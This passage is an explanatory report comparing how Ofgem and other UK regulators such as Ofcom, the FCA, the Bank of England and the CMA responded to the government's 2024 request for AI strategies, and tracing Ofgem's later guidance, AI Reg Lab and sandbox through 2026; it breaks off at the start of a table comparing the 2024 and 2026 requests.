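# How Ofgem and other UK regulators answered the government's 2024 request for AI strategies

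## What the government asked of Ofgem and other regulators

In March 2023 the UK government proposed to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through existing regulators, each working within its own remit and powers, rather than through a general AI law or a new AI agency. Under this sector-led model, financial regulators are responsible for how banks use AI, and the energy regulator for how power companies use it. In February 2024 ministers asked 13 regulators, including the Office of Gas and Electricity Markets (Ofgem), to publish their strategic approach to AI by 30 April.

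Ofgem regulates Great Britain's energy markets and networks. Its principal objective is to protect the interests of existing and future energy consumers, and its *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* treats net zero, economic growth and security of supply as part of that objective.

### The white paper of March 2023

The sector-led model comes from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government abolished in 2026. Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state at DSIT, presented the white paper to Parliament on 29 March 2023.

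Companies had complained to officials that AI already fell under a patchwork of separate laws, and that the lack of cross-sector rules left businesses uncertain and consumers wary. DSIT still decided against a single AI law, arguing that "rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold back innovation and leave the government slow to respond as the technology changed. It also rejected a new AI regulator for all sectors, which it thought would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of the existing expert bodies.

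DSIT asked regulators to focus on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself. In an example relevant to energy, it argued that it would be wrong to class every use of AI in critical infrastructure as high risk, because some uses, such as spotting superficial scratches on machinery, carry little risk. For similar reasons, DSIT did not write a legal definition of AI. It described two traits, adaptivity (a trained system can draw inferences that its programmers did not foresee) and autonomy (some systems make decisions without a person's continuing control), and expected regulators to work out definitions for their own fields.

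To hold all this together DSIT issued five principles, which build on an earlier set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when, how and why an organisation uses AI, and should be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
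- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility from development to use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

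These principles had no legal force of their own. On the fifth, DSIT acknowledged that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage". A household with a complaint about an energy supplier's algorithm would have to rely on existing routes.

DSIT expected each regulator to apply the principles to the uses of AI within its remit, to issue guidance on how the principles fit with existing law and what compliance involves, and to write joint guidance where a business answers to several regulators. Where two principles conflict, the regulator would have to decide which to prioritise. DSIT gave the example of a regulator that cannot judge whether an algorithm's outputs are fair without access to sensitive personal data.

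DSIT's own research found possible gaps in capability at "many, but not all, regulators". Some lacked technical knowledge of AI, or knowledge of how companies were using it to change their markets. Others had trouble sharing what they knew internally or working with regulators in neighbouring fields. In the white paper, the government did not propose extending any regulator's remit. It suggested a shared pool of AI experts as one remedy and asked for views on the idea.

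### The central function and the statutory duty

DSIT thought that if AI were left to separate regulators, they might interpret the same principle differently and some risks might fall outside all their remits. It therefore planned for a team inside government to carry out a set of central tasks, together called the central function. The team would keep a register of AI risks across the economy and watch for new ones. It would also look for obstacles that stopped regulators from applying the principles, such as a narrow remit, weak powers or a lack of skills. If no regulator's remit covered a serious risk, the team would identify ways to close the gap, such as changing one regulator's remit. Its other planned tasks included writing guidance for regulators, helping companies try out new products, educating the public and keeping UK rules compatible with those abroad.

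The central team's most important task for what followed was to monitor and evaluate the whole arrangement. DSIT wanted to know whether the regulators were reducing unacceptable risks and whether they were hindering innovation. It said an independent body might take over the central tasks in the longer term.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) already coordinated work among the competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators, but DSIT noted that it was not set up to do all of these jobs. Ofgem is not a member of the DRCF, so it had more to gain from a central team than the regulators that are.

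As a second support, DSIT expected to place a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the five principles, after a first period without legislation and "when parliamentary time allows". It planned this because some regulators had said they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles, and regulators can act only within the powers Parliament has given them.

"Due regard" is a fairly light obligation. A regulator would have had to show that it had taken account of the principles, but it could have used its expert judgement to conclude that its sector needed no new measures under a given principle. The duty would have bound only regulators, and would have affected companies only through what their regulators did in response. DSIT argued that the duty would give regulators a clear mandate and an incentive to act, while leaving them their discretion.

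DSIT would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles effectively without it. In March 2023, however, the government had no systematic way of collecting evidence about what regulators were doing.

### The consultation response of February 2024

DSIT consulted on the white paper for 12 weeks and received 409 written responses. Donelan (2024), in *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper Consultation Response*, told MPs on 6 February that the government was publishing its reply that day. The reply, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), left the white paper's design largely unchanged, keeping the five principles and the decision to begin without legislation.

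Respondents had supported the duty more strongly than the government now did. Most agreed that it would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates, though nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources for it. About a third wanted further targeted legal measures, many of them arguing for wider regulatory powers. Others feared that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and innovation. DSIT repeated that it anticipated a duty after a trial period, but said it currently thought the non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" and that it would keep the matter under review. Most respondents also said existing routes to redress were inadequate, and some asked for a dedicated AI ombudsman, which the government did not offer.

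The response added mostly administrative measures. DSIT had recruited a team to monitor risks across sectors. It promised a targeted consultation on its risk register during 2024, a steering committee of officials and regulators by the spring, and a review of gaps in regulators' powers and remits. It also published first guidance for regulators on applying the principles and announced £10 million to build up their AI skills and tools. Separately, the government made a case for future binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Existing regulators would remain responsible for the use of AI within each sector.

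In the response, DSIT also described regulators that were already acting in line with the white paper, and wrote that Ofgem and the Civil Aviation Authority were working on AI strategies to publish later in 2024. Ofgem's strategy was therefore not simply a product of the ministers' letter. The Civil Aviation Authority was not among the 13 regulators that the government asked to report.

### The letters to regulators

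DSIT's main stated reason for the 2024 request was transparency, so that the public could see how regulators were building the principles into their work. But it also said that its review of the regulators' plans would inform the decision on the statutory duty. The regulators were in effect supplying evidence the government lacked on whether the duty was needed.

A footnote to the consultation response names the addressees. Besides Ofgem they were:

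- the four DRCF members: Ofcom (communications), the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (data protection), the Financial Conduct Authority or FCA, and the Competition and Markets Authority or CMA
- the Bank of England
- the Equality and Human Rights Commission
- the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency
- Ofsted, which inspects schools and children's services in England, and Ofqual, which regulates qualifications there
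- the Legal Services Board
- the Office for Nuclear Regulation
- the Health and Safety Executive

The government also asked for an update from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of the Department for Business and Trade and so, unlike the rest, is not an independent regulator. When the letters came out on 15 February, DSIT's *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach* (2024) described the recipients as "an initial set" and encouraged all other regulators to consider publishing updates too. A later request from Kendall and Kyle, in *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, went to 19 regulators.

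Donelan usually wrote jointly with the minister whose department covers the regulator's field. According to the lawyer Phillips in *Ofgem's Strategic Approach to AI in the Energy Sector*, the letter to Ofgem came from DSIT and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The justice secretary co-signed the letter to the Legal Services Board (Donelan and Chalk, 2024, *Letter from DSIT and MoJ Secretaries of State*). The work and pensions secretary did the same for the nuclear regulator, according to the regulator itself (ONR), and a Treasury minister did so for the FCA and the Bank of England, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Only Donelan signed the letter to Ofcom.

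In the consultation response DSIT gave all the addressees, Ofgem included, the same outline. They should describe the steps they were taking in line with the white paper, analyse the AI risks in their sector and what they were doing about them, compare their present capability with what they needed, and set out their plans for the next 12 months. The letters to Ofcom and the CMA carry an annex that turns this outline into eight more detailed requests. Ministers encouraged each regulator to cover:

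1. how AI falls within its responsibilities, and which laws give it powers that matter for AI
2. the steps it had already taken to adopt the five principles, with concrete examples where possible
3. the guidance it had issued or planned on how the principles fit with existing law
4. its work to understand and manage AI risks in its sector, from bias and discrimination to cyber security, privacy and deliberate misuse
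5. where its responsibilities overlap with those of other regulators, and how its support for companies and its enforcement would deal with the risks and opportunities it had found
6. what it had done with other regulators on AI problems that cross their boundaries
7. its current capability set against what it needed, including the number of staff working partly or fully on AI, the budget for that work and the particular skills it required
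8. a forward look over the coming 12 months, including action on any gaps in capability, planned guidance or tools, and how it might prioritise its resources

The seventh item is the most demanding because it is the only request for figures. A regulator can describe its "steps" and "work" at length without revealing how many people are doing them. The eighth gives outsiders a dated list of promises to check against what the regulator did next.

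None of this was compulsory. On 1 February, in *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*, Donelan (2024) told Ofcom that, as an independent body, it was "best placed to determine" the "form and substance" of its response. The letter to the CMA uses the same words. Ministers asked for staff and budget numbers only "if possible", and regulators could point to documents they had already published instead of writing new ones. This restraint was reasonable because ministers weaken a regulator's independence when they dictate its strategy. But it also meant that the 13 regulators could each answer a different set of questions, and could leave out their budgets without breaking any rule.

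The letters to Ofcom and the CMA differ in a few places. Donelan reminded Ofcom that a statutory duty might become necessary later. Two weeks afterwards, Donelan and Badenoch (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, told the CMA only that the framework was non-statutory "for the time being". They also asked the CMA what opportunities it saw in AI, including uses in its own work, which the Ofcom letter mentions only in passing. They asked how regulators "propose to use their powers", while the Ofcom letter refers more loosely to the actions regulators are taking. It is hard to say how much these differences matter. The business secretary's co-signature may explain the interest in opportunities, and the missing line about the duty may just be an edit. The CMA's letter is dated 14 February, eight days after the consultation response listed the CMA among the regulators to which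 the government "has written", so the drafting was perhaps not very orderly.

Ofgem, at any rate, did not treat the exercise as optional. In the spring of 2024, in Ofgem's *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input*, the regulator told energy companies that DSIT's Office for AI would measure it on how it guided the sector to use AI responsibly. (DSIT had announced in February that it was dropping the Office for AI as a separate name.)

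On 1 May 2024, the day after the deadline, the government published the answers on a single page, *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024). The page includes all 13 regulators, including Ofgem, but not the Office for Product Safety and Standards.

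## The 2024 strategies of Ofgem and other regulators compared

Ofgem published its strategy on 30 April 2024, the deadline ministers had set. In this short paper, it concluded that existing law is enough to regulate AI in the energy sector, as long as Ofgem adds guidance and tools. Its AI taskforce had compared the five principles with energy law, collected examples of how energy companies use AI, and drawn up a matrix of risks to consumers, markets, companies and sustainability. Ofgem planned guidance for companies, an industry forum on good practice, and work on sandboxing, which lets firms test a product under a regulator's supervision. It was also preparing for a possible statutory duty.

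Ofgem did not answer the item in the ministers' annex that asked for figures, giving no number of staff working on AI, no budget, and no measure of its skills gap. Under the heading "Monitoring and enforcement" it listed only staff training and a store of good practice. Both may be useful, but neither would detect a supplier's algorithm that was breaking the rules.

### How far energy law covers the five principles

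Ofgem explained its main finding, that existing regulation is "adequate", in its call for input, a consultation that opened on 4 April. It told energy companies and consumer groups that their responses would help to develop its strategy, but the consultation closed on 17 May, 17 days after the strategy came out. The finding therefore rested on the taskforce's initial review and its earlier discussions with the sector.

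For each principle, the taskforce asked whether energy law covers it directly, indirectly or not at all. It counted fairness as a direct match because electricity supply licences already oblige suppliers to treat customers fairly, whatever technology they use. Transparency and contestability also had direct matches. Accountability and safety had only indirect matches. On accountability, suppliers must keep control of the assets they need to run the business, including IT systems, and Ofgem reasoned that this requirement covers the governance of AI if "sufficient control" amounts to effective governance. The taskforce found no match for explainability.

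Ofgem called the law adequate, which is a little odd because half of one principle has no basis in it. It defended this view by saying that energy rules mostly prescribe results and leave companies free to choose their technology. If a supplier's algorithm treats customers unfairly, the supplier has broken its licence, whether or not anyone can explain the algorithm. This works only when somebody notices the unfair treatment. Ofgem wrote that it seemed to have sufficient powers over the important risks "when detected", and conceded that breaches involving AI may be difficult to detect with its current methods. The strategy it published less than four weeks later had no plan for detecting them.

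Ofgem licenses companies that supply, generate or transport energy, but a software company that sells one of them a forecasting tool does not need a licence, which raises the question of who the rules bind. Ofgem listed duties in the supply chain among the new questions that AI raises, and promised to consider who is liable.

### The risks Ofgem identified

Ofgem offered its risk matrix to companies considering using AI. A company first rates how likely the system is to fail, on a four-step scale from "very unlikely" to expected in normal conditions. Autonomous, complex or adaptive systems count as more likely to fail, while simple rule-based ones in a stable setting count as less likely. The company then rates the consequences, from a minor inconvenience for a few people to a threat to personal safety, fundamental rights or national infrastructure. The two ratings give a risk level from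 low to very high.

Ofgem's worked example is an AI system that helps balance supply and demand on the national grid. Its failure could cause a power cut, so the risk is high or very high. The company should make failure less likely and design the system so that a failure would affect fewer customers. The risk is at least high whenever a failure could endanger people or national infrastructure, however unlikely that failure is. The likelihood levels are not defined with numbers, so two companies could reasonably rate the same system differently.

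The matrix works better for engineering than for the treatment of customers. Engineers can build in safeguards that catch a malfunction, but Ofgem acknowledged that it is hard to recognise when AI is producing unfair results, and to define unfairness beyond phrases such as "cause no deliberate harm". AI could help suppliers find vulnerable customers, or it could exclude some of them. Ofgem also thought it would be hard to build robust safeguards against the misuse of AI in dealing with consumers or analysing markets.

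Ofgem's main concern in energy markets was tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without any agreement between them. Algorithms make this easier because they can monitor rivals' prices, send signals to the market and work out which prices maximise joint profits, without human contact. Ofgem listed possible remedies, including market investigations, audits of algorithms and a new legal approach to what counts as an agreement. It warned that the more interventionist remedies could harm competition. For the time being, it proposed further talks with the CMA and energy regulators abroad.

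Ofgem also worried that attackers could interrupt the energy supply by targeting AI systems, and proposed to add AI to its existing work on cyber security. On sustainability, it cited a forecast that AI worldwide may need 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, around half of what the UK withdraws in a year.

Many of these risks had not yet arisen in 2024. Companies were already using AI to forecast renewable generation, answer customers and plan maintenance, mostly where a failure would do little harm. Ofgem expected autonomous energy trading and AI agents acting for consumers to come later. Poor or missing data was holding back the uses it considered most valuable, which run across the whole energy system. This makes Ofgem's preference for guidance over new rules easier to understand, but it also means the taskforce was judging the law against uses of AI it had not yet seen in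 practice.

### The laws the other regulators relied on

Four other regulators also considered their existing frameworks broadly suited to AI. Ofcom (2024) reported first, on 26 March. The FCA's *AI Update* followed on 22 April. Woods and Breeden (2024), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, wrote to ministers the same day for the Bank and its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. The CMA (2024) published its update on 29 April.

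The financial regulators have a stronger rule on accountability than Ofgem. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks, insurers and some other firms must make a senior manager responsible for each of their main activities. The FCA explained that any use of AI in one of those activities falls within some manager's responsibilities. Woods and Breeden added that a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach could face enforcement action. Ofgem can require suppliers to appoint fit and proper people to senior posts, but it had to argue by analogy that this requirement covers the oversight of AI.

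The financial regulators were not much better placed on explainability. The FCA admitted that its rules do not specifically address the transparency or explainability of AI. It relied on data protection law and on the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Bank had written rules, due to take effect in May 2024, on how banks manage the risks of their models. A model that is hard to explain may count as more complex under these rules and so need closer oversight. But banks do not have to make their models explainable, and they define explainability themselves. Woods and Breeden noted that only 23 firms fall under the rules, although these make up a large part of the banking sector.

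They were also the most open about principles they had not applied. They considered fairness more relevant to the FCA, which protects consumers. They wrote that the Bank had taken no action on contestability and redress because these are matters for consumer-facing regulators. In the FCA's case, a bank customer can complain to the firm about an AI decision and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

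Ofcom could draw on a new law, the Online Safety Act 2023. It requires online platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal or harmful content, including risks from AI systems that recommend content, and to take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom can also use its telecoms rules to order providers to block phone numbers used for fraud, which matters because AI makes scam calls more convincing.

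The CMA relied on competition and consumer law, which apply across the economy. It was the only one of the four to focus on the companies that build foundation models, the large AI models that other firms base their products on.

The ICO's position was simpler. Smith and Efiong, of the law firm Burges Salmon, quote its view that data protection law is "technology-neutral" and applies to any processing of personal data.

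### Guidance and new powers

The ICO already had the kind of guidance that Ofgem was promising. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO explains its strategic approach to AI* lists guidance on AI and data protection, on automated decisions and on explaining decisions made with AI, along with a risk assessment toolkit. But in *The UK ICO Publishes Its Strategy on AI Governance*, Simon, Levi and colleagues (2024) wrote that questions remained about how data protection law applies to AI and how companies can truly comply. Guidance alone may not give companies the certainty that Ofgem hoped for.

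The Bank, by contrast, had issued no guidance specific to AI. When the Bank and the FCA consulted the industry in 2022, respondents saw no clear need for a separate AI framework but wanted clarification in a few areas, including data. Woods and Breeden counted around ten pieces of regulation that touch on how large banks govern their data, with no overarching requirement. Ofcom had told broadcasters in 2023 that they are accountable for AI-generated media under the existing Broadcasting Code, and had published draft codes for online platforms. The CMA had written its own six principles for foundation models, such as access to data and computing power, and was considering guidance on consumer law for firms that use chatbots.

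None of the four regulators asked for a general AI law, but the CMA was waiting for new powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, then before Parliament. The bill would let it enforce consumer law directly, with large fines, and examine and test the algorithms of the most powerful technology companies. Such access would help detect breaches that are hard to see from outside, a problem Ofgem had raised. Ofgem did not ask for anything similar, although it mentioned algorithm audits as one possible response to collusion.

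Ofgem had only promised to look at the supply chain issue, while the financial regulators were consulting on a regime that might help address it. The regime would cover "critical third parties", outside companies whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. If many banks came to depend on one AI provider, the Treasury could bring that provider under the regime by designating it.

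### Staff, budgets and skills

The table compares Ofgem's answers with those of Ofcom, the FCA, the Bank and the CMA on the main items in the annex.

| Regulator | Law it relied on | Main risks it named | Guidance on AI | Staff figures | AI budget | Plans for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofgem | Gas and electricity acts, licence conditions, competition law | Unfair treatment, collusion, system failure, cyber attack, energy and water use | Promised | None | None given | Industry forum, guidance, possible sandbox |
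| Ofcom | Online safety, communications and telecoms security acts | Synthetic media, personalisation, threats to security and resilience | Note to broadcasters, draft codes for online platforms | Over 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI | None given | Research on testing AI models and detecting synthetic media |
| FCA | Consumer Duty, senior managers regime, rules on systems and resilience | Bias, exclusion of customers, reliance on large technology firms | Existing rules matched to the five principles | Over 75 data scientists recruited | None given | Third survey of machine learning, possible AI sandbox |
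| Bank of England | Senior managers regime, rules on models, outsourcing and resilience | Herding in markets, cyber risk, links between firms | None specific to AI | 82 data scientists, plus 10 in another directorate | None given | Third survey of machine learning, study of financial stability |
| CMA | Competition and consumer law | Control of key inputs by large firms, collusion, misleading information | Six principles for foundation models | Over 80 in its data unit, about 70 in its digital markets unit | None given | Reports on AI chips and foundation models, closer review of partnerships |

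No regulator in the table gave a budget for AI. The staff figures are hard to compare because each regulator counted something different. Ofcom came closest to what ministers had asked for, reporting about 60 AI experts in its data and technology teams, some of whom had built AI tools. It did not say how many of them work on regulating companies.

Of the Bank's 82 data scientists, 37 work in a directorate within its monetary policy area, and some of the Bank's AI work is economic forecasting. Woods and Breeden said it would be hard to give a precise number of staff working on AI policy because people across the institution contribute to it. As an example, they said about 40 people supported the 2022 discussion paper on AI. They expected no change in the resources for regulating firms' use of AI.

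The CMA's data unit includes data scientists, behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists, but the CMA wrote only that "a number of" them have expertise relevant to AI. Its plan to have around 200 people working on digital markets is the closest thing to a staffing target in these documents, though it covers much more than AI.

The FCA acknowledged that ministers had encouraged it to compare its capability with what it needed. It described the division it had set up in 2021 and the kinds of specialist it had hired, but did not make the comparison. Ofcom, the CMA and the Bank did not make one either. Sidley's *ICO Publishes Its Strategic Approach to Regulating AI* lists five subjects in the ICO's strategy, none of them staff or skills: the opportunities and risks of AI, the role of data protection law, the ICO's own work, upcoming developments and collaboration.

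Like other regulators, Ofgem left out a budget and a measured skills gap, but it was the only one in the table to give no staff figure of any kind.

### Why the answers differ

The strategies differ largely because the regulators have different jobs. The Bank protects financial stability, so it worried that AI might lead many firms to make the same trades at once. Ofcom worried about fake images and voices, and Ofgem about power cuts. Malcolm Dowden, a data protection lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, said that regulators were "having to find the limits of their sectoral remits" and work out when to cooperate. Ofgem and the CMA shared a concern about collusion by algorithm, and Ofcom and the CMA shared one about prices set for each customer.

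Cooperation was easier for the members of the DRCF. They were jointly launching an AI and Digital Hub, where companies could get informal advice in one place on questions that cross several remits. The CMA and the ICO were also writing a joint statement on foundation models. Ofgem, which was not a member, held a workshop on AI and consumers in December 2023 with the FCA, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Citizens Advice and the Energy Ombudsman. It also discussed collusion with the CMA and the FCA.

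Earlier work on AI probably explains the differences between the strategies at least as much as remit does. The Bank and the FCA had surveyed financial firms on machine learning in 2019 and 2022, run a forum with the industry from 2020 to 2022, and then asked whether existing rules were sufficient. They could therefore support their claim to ministers that their rules could cope with published evidence, though some of it came from firms that would have been subject to any new rules. The CMA had published a paper on the harms of algorithms in 2021 and a first report on foundation models in September 2023. Ofgem was still finishing what it called its "discovery" phase when the ministers' letter arrived.

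Team size may also explain why Ofgem's paper is thinner. Ofcom, the FCA, the Bank and the CMA all have specialist data or technology teams with dozens of staff, and Ofgem may have had far fewer people to spare. Ofgem gave no figure, so we can't tell, though it could easily have provided one if its team was small.

These documents are self-reports, and they are weakest on results. Ofcom, the FCA, the Bank and the CMA did not describe any case in which they had found a company breaking their rules through its use of AI, and neither did Ofgem in its call for input. That could mean that companies were complying, or that nobody had looked closely. The promises are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a forum, a sandbox or a piece of guidance has appeared. Judging whether it is adequate requires evidence that no regulator could have supplied in April 2024.

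## What the regulators have done since 2024

Ofgem kept the main promise of its 2024 strategy by publishing guidance on AI for energy companies in May 2025, which it revised in May 2026. It has also run exercises with companies and designed a sandbox, though it planned no tests in it before early 2027. Evidence of the industry forum it promised is harder to find. Ofgem has maintained throughout that energy law needs no new rules for AI.

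### How the guidance changed after consultation

In its draft of December 2024, Ofgem called the existing framework "adequate" and aimed to avoid placing additional requirements on energy companies. Forty-two organisations and individuals responded. Most were energy or technology companies, and Citizens Advice was the only national consumer group. Ofgem reported broad support, with a critical minority. Some critics wanted less prescription, while others wanted more specific responsibilities for regulated companies. Critics also questioned whether the existing framework could deal with AI.

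Energy UK, a trade association whose members provide over 95% of the energy supply for UK homes, argued for less prescription in its response to Ofgem's draft guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector guidance* (2025). It agreed with Ofgem that AI needed no new requirements, but some of its members thought the draft implied a particular way of running a company. Energy UK objected to a line that "expected" organisations to designate an AI officer, and to another that expected boards and senior managers to drive AI strategy.

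Ofgem softened both in the 2026 edition. It says companies should consider the benefits of designating someone such as an AI officer. It describes larger companies' AI strategies as "typically driven at board level" but doesn't tell companies to do this. Ofgem also replaced the draft's "Expectation" headings with "Good practice", a change Energy UK had not asked for.

The final text, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), called the framework "appropriate" instead of "adequate". In the foreword, Ofgem's chief executive, Jonathan Brearley, wrote that the regulator had not ruled out going further. A year later, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) observed that AI had moved from early pilots to increasing operational use, including in customer service, pricing and automated decisions. Some of the uses Ofgem had only expected in 2024 had arrived. It still reached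 the same conclusion about the law, but qualified this as its "current understanding".

### Legal status and content

On the web page for *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, Ofgem describes the guidance as good practice that it encourages the sector to adopt. The guidance is not binding, but companies must still follow their licence conditions and the law, and Ofgem warns them that using AI does not excuse or mitigate a breach. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover and order it to compensate customers. For breaches of competition law, the limit is 10% of global turnover, and Ofgem can ask a court to disqualify directors for up to 15 years.

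Energy UK had asked Ofgem to make clear that it would not use the guidance for compliance purposes. Ofgem presented the guidance as a complement to existing rules, but wrote that it may consider a company's adherence to AI standards and frameworks when assessing compliance. Voluntary good practice could therefore still matter in an investigation.

Ofgem built the guidance around four outcomes: safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability. These differ from the government's five principles because Ofgem added sustainability and treated transparency and accountability as ways to reach the outcomes. Energy UK worried that separate principles for energy would discourage innovation and confuse customers about why other industries treat them differently.

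A company that follows the guidance would first explain why AI is a better choice than an older technology. It would then assess what could go wrong and how serious the consequences would be. Ofgem suggests using a risk matrix for this, but refers companies to one from the National Cyber Security Centre rather than the one Ofgem drew up in 2024. Next, the company would test the AI together with the people and equipment around it. Ofgem considers this necessary because it may be impossible to establish how uncertain an AI component is in isolation. Much of the system's reliability therefore has to come from its surroundings, such as a conventional safety system that shuts equipment down. After launch, the company would watch for changes in the system's behaviour and keep its staff trained. Ofgem recommends human oversight but warns that people may trust the AI too much or too little.

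The main change in the second edition concerns explainability, the half of a principle for which Ofgem had found no basis in energy law in 2024. After workshops in early 2026, Ofgem added a practice under which organisations keep records of the basis for AI decisions, let users escalate decisions that look wrong, biased or opaque, and tell people in plain terms where they use AI. Ofgem also added a section on household energy data. Detailed consumption data can reveal when residents are at home, and a supplier's model might infer a household's social and economic circumstances from it. Ofgem warned that such inferences could affect the prices or tariffs customers are offered without their knowledge.

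In grid management, Ofgem treats explainability as a requirement, not just good practice. It reasons that because companies already have a duty to be transparent about the adjustments they make, AI's influence on those adjustments must be explainable to a degree that fits the risk. Elsewhere it still accepts "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can fully trace, as long as the company manages the extra uncertainty. Suppliers have clearer advice on explainability than they had in 2024, but mostly no new obligations.

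Ofgem had also promised to consider who is liable when a company buys its AI from someone else. It has since said that a company cannot outsource responsibility, and that contracts should set out who bears which risks. This approach works less well where the company cannot choose its supplier. Energy UK had pointed out that licensees have no choice about contracting with some of the third parties they rely on, including the bodies that run the industry's codes.

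On collusion, Ofgem told companies to keep an audit trail showing that they had checked their AI against competition law, and warned that IT directors and managers can be personally responsible for a breach. Ofgem had listed audits of algorithms among the remedies in 2024, but the companies carry out these checks themselves. It applied the existing bans on anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position, but did not settle the harder case of tacit collusion.

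### The AI Reg Lab

Ofgem's AI Reg Lab is a table-top exercise. An energy company and its technology partner discuss a real or hypothetical use of AI with independent experts, who compare it with the guidance and the wider rules. Ofgem ran a pilot in February 2025 and has held labs about every four months since October 2025. Ofgem says that taking part does not bring regulatory approval or endorsement.

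Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) describes the February 2026 lab, which examined one company's pilot of generative AI for its equipment records. The system would sort old records and fill in missing information, partly with synthetic data, which is generated by a computer rather than measured. The company hoped this would eventually help it predict when equipment needs maintenance. Participants worried that engineers might mistake an invented entry for a measured one and make a dangerous error. They wanted the system to mark its inferences clearly and keep a full record of what it had changed and why. They also warned that confidential data could leak through cloud services.

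In July 2026 participants discussed AI that helps companies decide where to invest in critical infrastructure. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), they agreed that people must stay accountable for these decisions, and that nobody should rely on a recommendation for a major investment if it "cannot be explained or challenged". The second point is stricter than Ofgem's guidance on black boxes. But Ofgem published the findings as participants' views, not as its policy, so they give companies no certainty.

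The February findings are more useful than the July lessons because they deal with a particular system. Most of the July lessons, such as the importance of good data and skilled staff, were already in the guidance. Publishing the findings may be the closest Ofgem has come to creating the store of good practice it planned in 2024.

### The technical sandbox

The Reg Lab involves only discussion. To let companies test AI, Ofgem proposed a technical sandbox, asking for initial views in July 2025 and consulting on a pilot from January to March 2026. Ofgem announced in its *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), published on 3 June, that it would go ahead with a 12-month pilot. Companies will test AI in an environment separate from live energy systems, using representative, anonymised or synthetic data, and in some cases real operational data under controls. Ofgem will publish what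 it learns, without confidential details.

Most of the 32 responses supported the idea, and the main disagreement was over who could lead a project. Ofgem limited the lead role to licensed companies, market participants and operators of essential services, with technology companies joining as partners. Some respondents argued that this would hold back start-ups and specialist AI developers. Ofgem kept the limit because it wanted someone it already had powers over to be accountable. This seems sensible for a first pilot, but it means a developer with a promising system needs an energy company to sponsor it.

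The sandbox does not relax any rules, and a successful test does not amount to approval. Companies that need flexibility in the rules for a live trial must use a separate scheme, the Energy Regulation Sandbox.

Ofgem planned to publish guidance for participants in autumn 2026, open applications in late autumn and begin testing in early 2027. It made the launch "subject to readiness". In early December 2026, a web search found neither the guidance nor an announcement of the launch. The pilot may be delayed, or it may have started with little publicity. Even if the pilot is on time, Ofgem does not expect to publish the lessons from it until the end of 2027, more than three and a half years after it first promised work on sandboxing.

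### Testing whether AI works as intended

In 2024 Ofgem admitted that its methods might miss breaches involving AI. The closest it has come to addressing this is *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input that ran from 17 June to 12 August. AI assurance means checking whether a system meets the relevant requirements and showing others the evidence. It can include testing for bias, trying to make the system fail, monitoring it in use, and external audits.

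Ofgem acknowledged that good governance may not give enough confidence about how AI systems perform in practice or what outcomes they produce. Its early discussions with the sector had suggested that companies varied widely in how they governed AI, did not agree on what counts as sufficient evidence of good outcomes, and had limited means of monitoring systems in real time. Ofgem asked companies how they show that their AI is safe and fair, and which risks are hardest to link to real results.

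The call for input introduced no new requirements. Ofgem has since proposed good practice guidance in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. Such guidance could help companies find their own mistakes, but it would help Ofgem detect breaches only if companies shared their evidence or Ofgem asked for it.

These gaps also make it hard to tell what Ofgem's work has achieved. Its guidance, labs and consultations show that it has been active, but not whether they led any supplier to change an algorithm or protected any customer from unfair treatment.

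### Promises that are hard to trace

In its 2026 guidance, Ofgem listed 13 steps in developing the guidance and its regulatory tools, from the 2024 call for input to its plans for summer 2026. The list includes workshops and wider engagement with the sector, but not the industry forum Ofgem promised in 2024. Ofgem does recommend that companies share lessons through forums, and it may hold open forums during the sandbox pilot, but neither is the forum it promised. The list also omits the staff training planned under "Monitoring and enforcement", though Ofgem could easily have trained staff without announcing it.

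The list covers only guidance and tools, so it doesn't show whether Ofgem has ever taken enforcement action against a company over its use of AI.

### The 2026 request

On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, the science secretary, and Peter Kyle, the business secretary, wrote to 19 regulators to ask for plans to support safe AI innovation. Ten of the 13 regulators asked in 2024, including Ofgem, were asked again (if the Prudential Regulation Authority counts as the Bank of England). Ofcom, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Office for Nuclear Regulation were not. Kendall and Kyle said they had chosen sectors where AI has the most potential. The nine additions include the regulators for water, railways and aviation.

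The table sets the 2024 request beside the template letter in Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*.

| | 2024 request | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
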